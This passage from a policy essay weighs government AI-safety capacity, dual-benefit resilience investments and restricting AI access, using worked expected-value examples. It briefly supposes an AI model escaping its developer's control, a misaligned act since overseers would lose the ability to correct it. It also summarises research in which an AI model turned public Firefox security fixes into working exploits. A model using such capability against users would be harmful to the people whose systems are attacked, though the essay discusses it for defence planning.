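The government therefore needs rough forecasts of how likely the transition is and whether it will come too soon. Errors in the two can offset each other, because people who expect danger soon often also think it more likely. Someone who puts the probability of the transition at 50%, but sees only a 10% chance of being ready in time, expects a net gain of 0.5 × 0.1 × 80 − 1 = 3 units. Someone who puts the probability at 5% and the chance of being ready at 90% expects a gain of 2.6. Both could vote for the same budget, but the first person still expects to lose 46 of the original 50 units, so they would see capacity as worth funding even though it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

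Some people would still vote against building this capacity. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and at that probability the expected saving is less than a tenth of a unit. To persuade such sceptics, supporters would have to show that the capacity also helps with smaller, likelier harms, such as ordinary cyberattacks.

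Experts also need to be paid every year. If the capacity costs 1 unit a year and the government pays for ten years before the transition, the break-even probability rises to 12.5%, even if the capacity is certain to be ready. A government can reduce this cost by keeping some experts on call. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of people from the private sector who would advise the government in an emergency. This might also shorten the lead time, because government hiring is slow and salaries are far below those at AI companies. Britain gives AISI about ten times as much as the United States gives its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

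### Paying to learn sooner

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to invest in knowledge. They advocate "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal". Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists three parts to this: funding research on the risks of AI in use instead of on abstract capabilities, monitoring those risks, and treating evidence collection as a primary goal.

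In the example of the strict law, research could be valuable if it brought the answer sooner. If it cut the chance of being too late from 80% to 50%, the government's best choice would change from passing the law, at a cost of 30, to waiting, at an expected cost of 26, so the research would be worth 4 units. If it cut the chance only from 95% to 70%, it would be worth nothing, because the government should pass the law at once with or without the research. Governments should therefore first fund research that could change what they do.

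Monitoring AI in use can reveal problems that tests missed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. They also point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

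Governments could learn from these failures because society survived them. Monitoring of this kind works well if AI harms start small and spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It would reveal much less about a model that escaped its developer's control before release. To address that danger, a government needs expert testers and access to unreleased models, both of which Winter and Bullock want.

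More research may not settle the question in time, as Anthropic found with its wet-lab trial. Pindyck saw little sign that the main uncertainties about global warming, acid rain or species extinction would ever go away, although scientists kept learning. A government that waits for certainty about AI might wait forever, so it also needs to decide how much evidence is enough to act.

### Misuse and capture

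A government with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also point out that most of their measures provide information and staff, which are harder to abuse than the power to shut companies down.

For the same reason, they don't ask for wider emergency powers. They cite a dispute in which, by their account, the US Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime. Yet they concede that a government may need rapid executive action if terrorists get hold of an AI-designed weapon or people lose control of an AI system. Leaving out those powers could therefore make government capacity less effective. If capacity cut the loss only to 50 instead of 20, the break-even probability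 would rise from 1.25% to 2%.

Companies could also capture the regulator. Most people who understand the most advanced models work for AI companies, and the British government counts hiring researchers from those companies as a measure of AISI's success. Some of these hires may later go back, or continue to see things as their old colleagues do. Independence from politicians is another problem. According to a reader of Bullock's article, a Supreme Court ruling in June lets the president dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency in that position would struggle to keep expert staff through a change of government, or to report a danger that the president preferred to ignore.

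### Political will, and who benefits from waiting

Winter and Bullock recommend their measures partly because these are more realistic than a treaty or a ban on data centres. But Congress has so far not treated even modest measures as urgent. Winter and Bullock say that politicians saw a Senate bill to set up federal testing of AI models as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of passing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also notes that governments are reluctant to invest in resilience, even though doing so does not require extraordinary powers.

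Capacity is also useless if nobody acts on what it reveals. If there is an even chance of being ready in time and, separately, an even chance that the government will use the capacity well, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 × 80), or 5%. A 2% chance of misuse that costs 50 units would add 1 unit to the expected cost and raise the break-even probability to 10%. Capacity could improve the odds of action, since warnings from a public institute may persuade people who would distrust the same warnings from a company. But Anthropic expected evidence of danger to prompt governments to act, and it was disappointed.

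The strategy suits AI companies in the short term. They share information but avoid restrictions, and they can always argue that the need for regulation is not yet clear. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more government testing. Bullock argues that companies should want a capable regulator because, without one, a sudden public demand for action could produce clumsy rules. This is plausible, and a policy can benefit both companies and the public.

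Waiting could make later regulation harder. Companies gain money and influence as they grow, and restricting AI becomes more expensive once a country's hospitals and banks depend on it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once a government has chosen one, and the same may be true of a decision not to regulate. Their essay sets no date or test result that would end the waiting, but it lists if-then rules among its flexible tools. A legislature could therefore adopt a trigger for regulation along with the new capacity. Proposing one would also show whether companies support regulation when it has a definite starting point.

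People who want strict rules now can support building government capacity without agreeing to wait, and Winter and Bullock invite them to do so. Based on the figures for the strict law, anyone who thinks the chance of learning too late is above 64% should vote for both the law and the capacity.

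## Resilience investments that pay off with or without an AI catastrophe

An air filter in a classroom works without further government decisions, unlike a new testing institute, and it works against both engineered viruses and flu. Many resilience investments have everyday uses like this, and some are worth their cost for those uses alone, so governments can justify them without forecasting AI. But governments rarely have enough money for every such project, and choosing between them can still require those forecasts.

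### The dual-benefit test

Suppose a project costs C. It brings a benefit B0 if no AI catastrophe ever threatens, and an extra benefit B1 if one does. If *p* is the probability that one threatens while the project is in place, the project is worthwhile when

B0 + *p* × B1 > C.

If a project's everyday benefits (B0) alone exceed its cost (C), it passes at any probability of catastrophe (*p*), which makes it "no-regret" in the usual sense. Otherwise it breaks even when *p* is (C − B0) ÷ B1, where B1 is the added benefit if a catastrophe happens. Everyday benefits can lower this threshold a lot. For example, a project with a C of 10 and a B1 of 400 needs a *p* above 2.5% if B0 is zero, but only above 1% if B0 is 6.

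Call that last project B, and compare it with a project A that also costs 10 but has a B0 of 12 and a B1 of 20. (The figures are illustrative.) Project A passes without any AI forecast. A government with 20 units to spend could fund both if it thinks *p* is above 1%. With only 10 units it has to choose, and B is the better buy when

6 + 400*p* > 12 + 20*p*,

which is true when *p* is above about 1.6%. The table applies this to the estimates that four groups gave the Forecasting Research Institute. They are only rough stand-ins for *p*, because they cover extinction or existential catastrophe by any route up to 2100.

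| Group | Estimate used as *p* | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.12% | 2.0 | −3.5 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.1 | −2.5 |
| AI experts | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Concerned group | 20% | 6 | 76 |

All four groups would gain from funding A, but two of them would gain much more from funding B. A government with a fixed budget therefore can't decide what to fund from their agreement on A alone.

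As with the modest package, whether even project A is worth funding can depend on a forecast once it is compared with other uses of the money. If hospitals return 1.5 units of benefit for every unit spent, project A is the better investment only if *p* is above 15%, and project B only if *p* is above 2.25%.

Estimating B0 also requires forecasts, such as how often new diseases will spread, but forecasters can base these on a long record of ordinary outbreaks and break-ins.

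### Biosecurity

Laboratories can test sewage for viruses and often detect an outbreak before many patients reach a hospital. The US programme has cost about $125 million a year. Suppose a pandemic would cost the country $10 trillion and has a 2% chance of starting in any year, for an expected annual loss of $200 billion. The programme then pays for itself, without any assumption about AI, if early warning reduces that loss by about 0.06%.

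The value of *p* does affect which version of the programme to buy. A laboratory that tests only for known viruses may miss one that somebody has designed, but sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal it. Suppose sequencing adds 5 units to the cost, 2 to B0 and 100 to B1. The addition is worthwhile only if *p* is above (5 − 2) ÷ 100, or 3%, even if the basic programme is easily worth its cost. Supporters of a dual-benefit project should therefore assess each layer separately, because the project as a whole can be worthwhile even when one layer is not.

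Filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill airborne germs without anyone having to identify the germs first. Suppose, for illustration, that an air purifier costs a school $200 a year per classroom and each missed school day costs a family $50. The purifier would then pay for itself by preventing four missed days a year. The evidence on how many it would prevent is mixed. During the 1941 measles epidemic, classrooms with ultraviolet lamps in and around Philadelphia had far fewer cases than classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere found much smaller effects, probably because children also infected one another on buses and outside school. A city that cleans the air in only one kind of building may therefore get much less than a proportional share of the benefit of cleaning the air in all of them.

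In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) calls measures like these "dual-use protections". Stronger biosecurity would address known shortfalls in dealing with natural disease even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. If somebody released an engineered virus, Jackson expects resilience to be critical in the first phase of the pandemic, before other responses are available. But he concludes from COVID-19 that resilience is hard to build at every level of society, and may become harder.

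Companies that manufacture DNA can screen orders by checking whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, list such screening among the steps that help whether or not the threat comes from AI. They also suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

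They are right that screening would stop a terrorist who had never used AI, but its B0 is much smaller than that of clean air because it does nothing against flu and biological attacks have been rare. Screening looks more like project B. It is cheap, but the case for spending heavily on it depends on how likely people think such attacks are, and AI is a main reason for expecting more of them.

Screening also works badly when only some suppliers do it. If four out of five suppliers screen their orders, a careful attacker will buy from the fifth. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework requiring federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The delay had little to do with money, since checking an order costs far less than responding to an outbreak.

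### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Criminals exploit software flaws every day, so fixing them has a large B0. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They added that AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A hospital has good reason to fix its software even if it thinks "months" is an exaggeration, but whether it should postpone other work to do so depends on how accurate that forecast is.

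The largest test of AI-assisted repair so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and it reports some flaws to open-source projects itself. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, less than 0.6%, as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

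Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. The ledger covers only the open-source findings that Anthropic reports itself, so it misses whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have found and quietly fixed in their own products. This omission matters because large companies have staff to make repairs. But the open-source backlog would be serious even if the ledger missed most of the fixes. If there were 20 times as many fixes as it records, nearly nine tenths of the open-source findings would still be unfixed.

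Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the new version. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can fix 20 flaws a month and an AI model reports 200. Doubling the reports to 400 produces no extra fixes, and may produce fewer if the volunteers have to spend time rejecting false alarms. Paying for a second team would double the number of fixes. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, makes a similar case for sustained investment after researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run many websites.

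### Proving that a flaw is absent

Even a diligent team can fix only the flaws that somebody finds, and a stronger AI model may find more. One common way to search for flaws is fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can never try every input, because even a program that reads only ten bytes has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs, which would take a computer about 38 million years to test at a billion a second.

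Formal verification proves mathematically that no input can cause a stated kind of failure, and a computer program checks each step of the proof. This used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude and the company Theorem verified parts of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that developers use to build other software.

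Anthropic began with fuzz tests that developers had already written. Software turned each test into a precise claim that the program would finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input up to a set size. Claude then wrote a proof of each claim. The proofs cover the compiled program that the computer runs, so they also rule out errors introduced in translating it from human-readable code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug was a buffer overflow, a classic security hole, in libexpat, a library that reads structured documents.

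Those fixes are an immediate benefit, and the proofs add protection that patching doesn't. A theorem about every input holds however capable the attacker is, so a defender who relies on it doesn't have to forecast how good AI will become at hacking.

The proofs apply only to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most phones and servers use other processors. The theorem also rules out only crashes, so a program that gave a password to the wrong person without crashing would still satisfy it.

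Buyers therefore have to decide which code to verify first. Astrangeattractor's newsletter article *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines a lower-risk bet, provided there is a concrete plan for people to adopt the verified version. The plan matters because a proof about a version that nobody installs has neither a B0 nor a B1. The article also recommends investing in tools that ordinary developers can use, and in other defences that could reach large programs sooner.

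### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve some of the most widely used ones. The US standards agency NIST therefore published "post-quantum" replacement standards in 2024, based on different problems that cryptographers believe a quantum computer could not solve. That year, the White House estimated that moving federal systems to the new standards, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

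Espionage was the original reason to move to quantum-resistant encryption. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting such messages. When messages must stay secret for *x* years and the move takes *y* years, it is already too late to protect some of them if such a computer arrives within *x* + *y* years. An organisation that must keep messages secret for ten years and needs five years to move should start now unless it is confident that no such computer will exist before about 2041.

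The case for switching to post-quantum cryptography has always depended on a forecast about quantum computing, not AI. A second reason to switch emerged on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Anyone who had already switched because of quantum computers was therefore also safe from these weaknesses, which hardly anyone had predicted. No catastrophe has followed, but this is the clearest example so far of a resilience project protecting against a danger it was not built for.

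*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the federal deadline for the switch forward from 2035 to 2030, and that Google set itself a target of 2029. From 1 January, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

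However, the weakness could have been in the new standards instead. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme that was still under consideration. In November, Anthropic shared a separate quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's main post-quantum standards. A group of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer against the smallest versions of these standards, so it is nowhere near practical. The group expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether that will make the standards any easier to break.

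CIRG still recommends continuing the move, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. But it advises organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to make each one easy to replace. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of breaking one scheme within a decade and a 5% chance of breaking another. If the two breakthroughs are independent, the chance that both schemes fail is 0.5%. If a single advance in AI mathematics would break both, it could be as high as 5%. Being able to replace a scheme quickly helps in either case, and nobody has to guess which scheme will fail. Some equipment on sale today may never allow its schemes to be replaced, so buying the right equipment now matters as much as choosing the right algorithm.

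The cryptographer Matthew Green, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since organisations were already replacing their old ones. His optimism is justified only while some of the problems that codes rely on remain hard to solve. A rushed change can also disrupt the systems it should protect. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster but recommends a "measured approach" for most others.

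### Resilience as a hedge

Jackson expects frequent AI accidents that are damaging but not catastrophic, which gives countries a reason to invest in resilience even without a natural pandemic or an AI catastrophe. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined. Jackson applies this idea to AI agents because they act fast and are joining systems that are already complex. He then asks how countries would compete in a world where such accidents are common.

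He sets extinction and radical abundance aside and describes four futures in between. AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption ranges from small to much larger than the benefits. Resilience is a hedge that becomes more valuable as the accidents get worse. Many of the measures are simple. Infrastructure operators could keep a way of running without AI, companies could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, and people could keep some money in an account that their agent cannot access. Most of these would help even if no one knew whether a criminal, a foreign government or the AI itself caused the trouble.

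Jackson argues that resilience could let a country overtake one that developed advanced AI first. In his example, AI brings each country 100 units a year, and accidents cost the leader 98 and the latecomer 5% less, or 93.1. The leader gains 2 a year and the latecomer 6.9, so a latecomer that starts five years after the leader catches up about two years later. If accidents instead cost the leader 102, the leader loses 2 a year while the latecomer still gains 3.1.

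The result is much weaker if AI is fairly safe. If accidents cost the leader 10 and the latecomer 9.5, the leader gains 90 a year and the latecomer 90.5. The latecomer starts 450 units behind and needs 900 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in his most favourable future, but the competitive argument depends heavily on accident costs being close to AI's benefits. The calculation also leaves out the cost of resilience. In the first example, measures that cost more than 4.9 units a year would cancel the advantage.

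Even so, adding ordinary AI accidents to B0 makes sense, because they happen often enough to test a forecast. Jackson's measures would do much less in the extreme cases he sets aside, such as a permanent loss of control. Whether resilience can replace restrictions on AI is a separate dispute.

### Why useful projects still lack money

A project can be worth more than it costs and still go unfunded because one party pays and many benefit. AI companies test too little for the same reason. Suppose cleaner air in an office building costs the owner 10 and brings benefits of 12, of which 4 go to the owner, 5 to the tenants' families and 3 to the health service. The project passes the dual-benefit test, but the owner loses 6.

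Connected companies face another version of this problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers warned that businesses might not protect themselves if they expected careless partners to expose them anyway, and Jackson expects the same with AI. Suppose protection costs a company 10 and saves it 15, but only if all ten of its partners protect themselves too. Even if each partner is 95% likely to do so, the chance that all ten will is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The expected saving is then 9, so the company does not invest. Its partners can reason the same way, which leaves them all exposed even though they would gain from acting together. A shared standard or a legal requirement could solve this without a subsidy by making each company confident that the others will protect themselves.

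In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Restricting AI companies may need only a presidential decision, and it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fairer. So politicians may prefer restrictions even where resilience would do more good. The essay names schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended against cyberattacks, and they also have the least money to spend on defence.

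Recent budgets support this account. In August 2025, the US health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although manufacturers can adapt this type of vaccine quickly to a new virus. The president's budget request for 2026 would have cut the sewage-monitoring programme from about $125 million to $25 million. The everyday case for both was strong, and COVID-19 had recently demonstrated it to voters. Supporters therefore have reason to doubt that a good score on the dual-benefit test is enough to win funding.

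Cryptography has had more political support, including deadlines, but organisations still need money for engineers to meet them. A security executive quoted by Otto expects the move to post-quantum cryptography to be hardest for infrastructure operators and others without enough money or staff. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies promise to help organisations and governments make the change, but they do not commit a specific amount of money.

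### Whether the AI argument adds money or diverts it

AI has brought new donors, including the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI. In October 2025, the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and technical solutions for AI resilience, without saying how it would divide the money between them. Even a small share would be large compared with the sewage-monitoring budget. How much good the money does depends on what would have happened without it.

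Suppose a donor who worries about AI gives 10 units to project A, and the government responds by withdrawing 5 of its own. The grant then adds only half a project, with benefits of 6 + 10*p*. Project B, which the government would never have funded, offers 6 + 400*p*, so the donor should prefer it at any *p* above zero. If the government spends the 5 units it withdrew on something else with benefits of 5, the donor should prefer B only when *p* is above about 1.3%. The projects that are easiest to justify without AI can therefore be poor choices for donors whose concern is AI. This applies only where somebody else is likely to pay. If A would otherwise go unfunded for the reasons above, a grant to A adds all of its benefits.

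Public money carries the opposite risk. If worry about AI leads a health department to move 10 units from A to B, and *p* is really 0.38%, the total benefit falls from 12.1 to 7.5. For example, the department might cut routine disease monitoring to pay for defences against engineered viruses. Funding that depends on fear of AI may also end when the fear fades, and surveillance networks that close as a result can't detect later outbreaks.

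Project Glasswing shows that new resources can divert people's time as well as money. Anthropic supplied the computing power to find flaws, but volunteers had to check the reports and write many of the fixes for open-source software, and they had no more hours than before. A donor could correct this by paying maintainers for each flaw they fix, or by supplying a tested repair with each report, as Claude did for bugs it found during the October proofs. Either approach would cost more per finding, but would also protect users from ordinary criminals straight away.

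## Strengthening defences compared with restricting access to AI

A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is safer from hackers, whichever AI model they use. A government could also try to stop hackers from getting the most capable models. Supporters of each policy present it as the cautious choice, given that nobody knows how dangerous AI will become.

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this through export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing models, or a ban on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Resilience means preparing society to withstand dangerous abilities, on the assumption that they will spread.

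### The case against relying on restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan made their fullest case for resilience in May 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It rests on four premises:

- Restriction depends on one chokepoint, access to the model. A leak or a cheaper way to train models would leave an unprepared society exposed.
- Rivals can match the best models within months, because the main techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.
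- Enforcement has to keep tightening, until it covers open models, paid access to closed ones and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries.
- Better defences help wherever an attack comes from.

Enforcement has to tighten as training gets cheaper. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by two thirds every year. A government that monitors every training run above $10 million would start to miss runs that produce this ability in just over two years. After five years, training such a model would cost about $400,000, so the government would have to monitor small companies and university departments too.

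Kapoor and Narayanan also point to past overreactions. In 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later lifted most of the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These cases are a fair warning about overreach, but restrictions on AI are partly meant to address the risk that it could help someone start a pandemic, which encryption software could not do.

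They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They are open to some restrictions. They consider export controls on chips a modest step and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

People can support resilience without accepting the view that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, calls that view "deeply wrong" but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. If attackers' abilities are about to grow very fast, defenders have even more reason to hurry.

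### The case for extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who praised their original essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. Thompson wrote that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI that writes code might build better AI, which could build better AI still. He cites Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this will begin by 2028.

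According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been ordinary so far, but argues that past technologies are a poor guide because dangerous abilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee. He concludes that governments must be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Recent evidence on hacking supports the claim about unpredictability. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first estimate implies that the length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and the revised one implies 5.9-fold growth. AISI reported that two models then substantially exceeded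 both trends.

However, unpredictability is also a problem for restriction. A government can withhold only the abilities it knows about, and it cannot recall an open-weight model after someone discovers a new one. Thompson's premise is a good argument for testing models before release and for defences that work against many threats, but it doesn't show that a restriction would last.

Each side therefore relies on forecasts that its main argument leaves out.

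| Forecast | Answer that favours restriction | Answer that favours defences |
|---|---|---|
| How long restricted abilities stay restricted | Years | Months |
| Who gains more from AI | Attackers | Defenders |
| How fast people can install defences | Slowly | Quickly |
| Whether loss of control is a real possibility | Yes | No |

### How long a restriction lasts

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months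 behind the best closed models.

The gap in general ability is smaller. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open model on 3 December had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Public benchmarks may overstate open models' ability, though. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

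These figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that rivals catch up within months. But they come from conditions with few restrictions on open models, so they aren't evidence of how long a strict ban would remain effective. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A ban could lengthen the gap if developers obeyed it, but an American law would not bind the Chinese companies that make the leading open models. Estimating how long a restriction would remain effective therefore depends partly on forecasting Chinese policy.

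Defenders may also get more warning than these gaps suggest, because companies test their models privately before release. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defence because software makers have better access to their own code and were willing to pay for the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes were painful, and that for a while a 15-year-old could take down a major website.

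The advantage now depends heavily on how fast defenders act, because a published security fix can help attackers until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the AI model GLM-5.3 and the web browser Firefox. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. The model used these fixes to work out what the flaws were and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI tool designed for the same purpose.

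Both sides can find support in recent incidents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

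Attackers have not yet made much use of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic by November and identified only two that attackers had exploited. This is reassuring, but it covers only flaws that Anthropic reported and attacks that somebody noticed.

Biological attacks involve more physical steps than cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders several places to intervene. But producing a new vaccine takes much longer than releasing a software update, and a single successful attack could kill millions. A forecast that defenders will eventually win is therefore less reassuring for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

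### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a middle position that treats restriction as a way to buy time. She agrees that AI could soon help terrorists carry out massively harmful attacks, but thinks that trying to withhold such abilities indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

Toner's reason is that restrictions on misuse have to control a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Any fixed capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so the restrictions get harder to enforce. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Policies can also target the frontier, meaning the most capable system at any given time, which keeps getting more expensive to build.

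Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. Governments should use this time to build defences, for example by training infrastructure operators or stockpiling protective equipment. They can lengthen it by temporarily delaying the spread of a capability and by getting better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly describes adaptation as a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

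Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model two months before releasing it, and an open model gains the same ability six months after the release. Defenders then have eight months. If they need 18 months to install their defences, society is exposed for ten months. Assume a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack in each exposed month and none otherwise. The table compares a restriction that delays the open model by four months with a programme that halves the installation time.

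| Policy | Months available | Months needed | Months exposed | Chance of a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 18 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Restriction only | 12 | 18 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Faster defences only | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Both | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The restriction lowers the risk by 3.7 percentage points if defences are on their way but late. If defences are already fast, it lowers the risk by only 1 point, because most of the extra time goes unused. If defenders would take ten years, it makes little difference, cutting the risk over that decade from about 68% to 66%. A short delay therefore helps most when defenders are using the time to prepare.

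Theft of the model or slower defensive work could cancel the benefit. If a criminal stole the closed model a month after its release, defenders would have only three months, and the chance of an attack would be 14% with or without the restriction on open models. If the restriction also denied defenders the model and slowed their work by four months, society would still be exposed for ten months. Project Glasswing tries to avoid such a delay by giving selected defenders early access, but its backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that 18 months may be optimistic.

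The response to the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December is a real example of buying time. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research. Their joint statement includes a reason to hurry: "American labs are not the only research labs." If another laboratory found the same weaknesses in a year, the two companies should by then have finished switching to new encryption, but many government systems might not have.

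In this case the replacement standards already exist, so defenders only have to install them. When no defence exists yet, the buffer has to be long enough to invent one as well as install it. Toner accepts that buffers may be too short if AI advances very fast, especially if several new threats arrive together.

### Prevention and the next unit of effort

Restricting access is one form of prevention, along with safety tests and safeguards built into models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha says that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but asserts this in one sentence and offers no calculation. Most of the paper is instead about where additional effort would do the most good.

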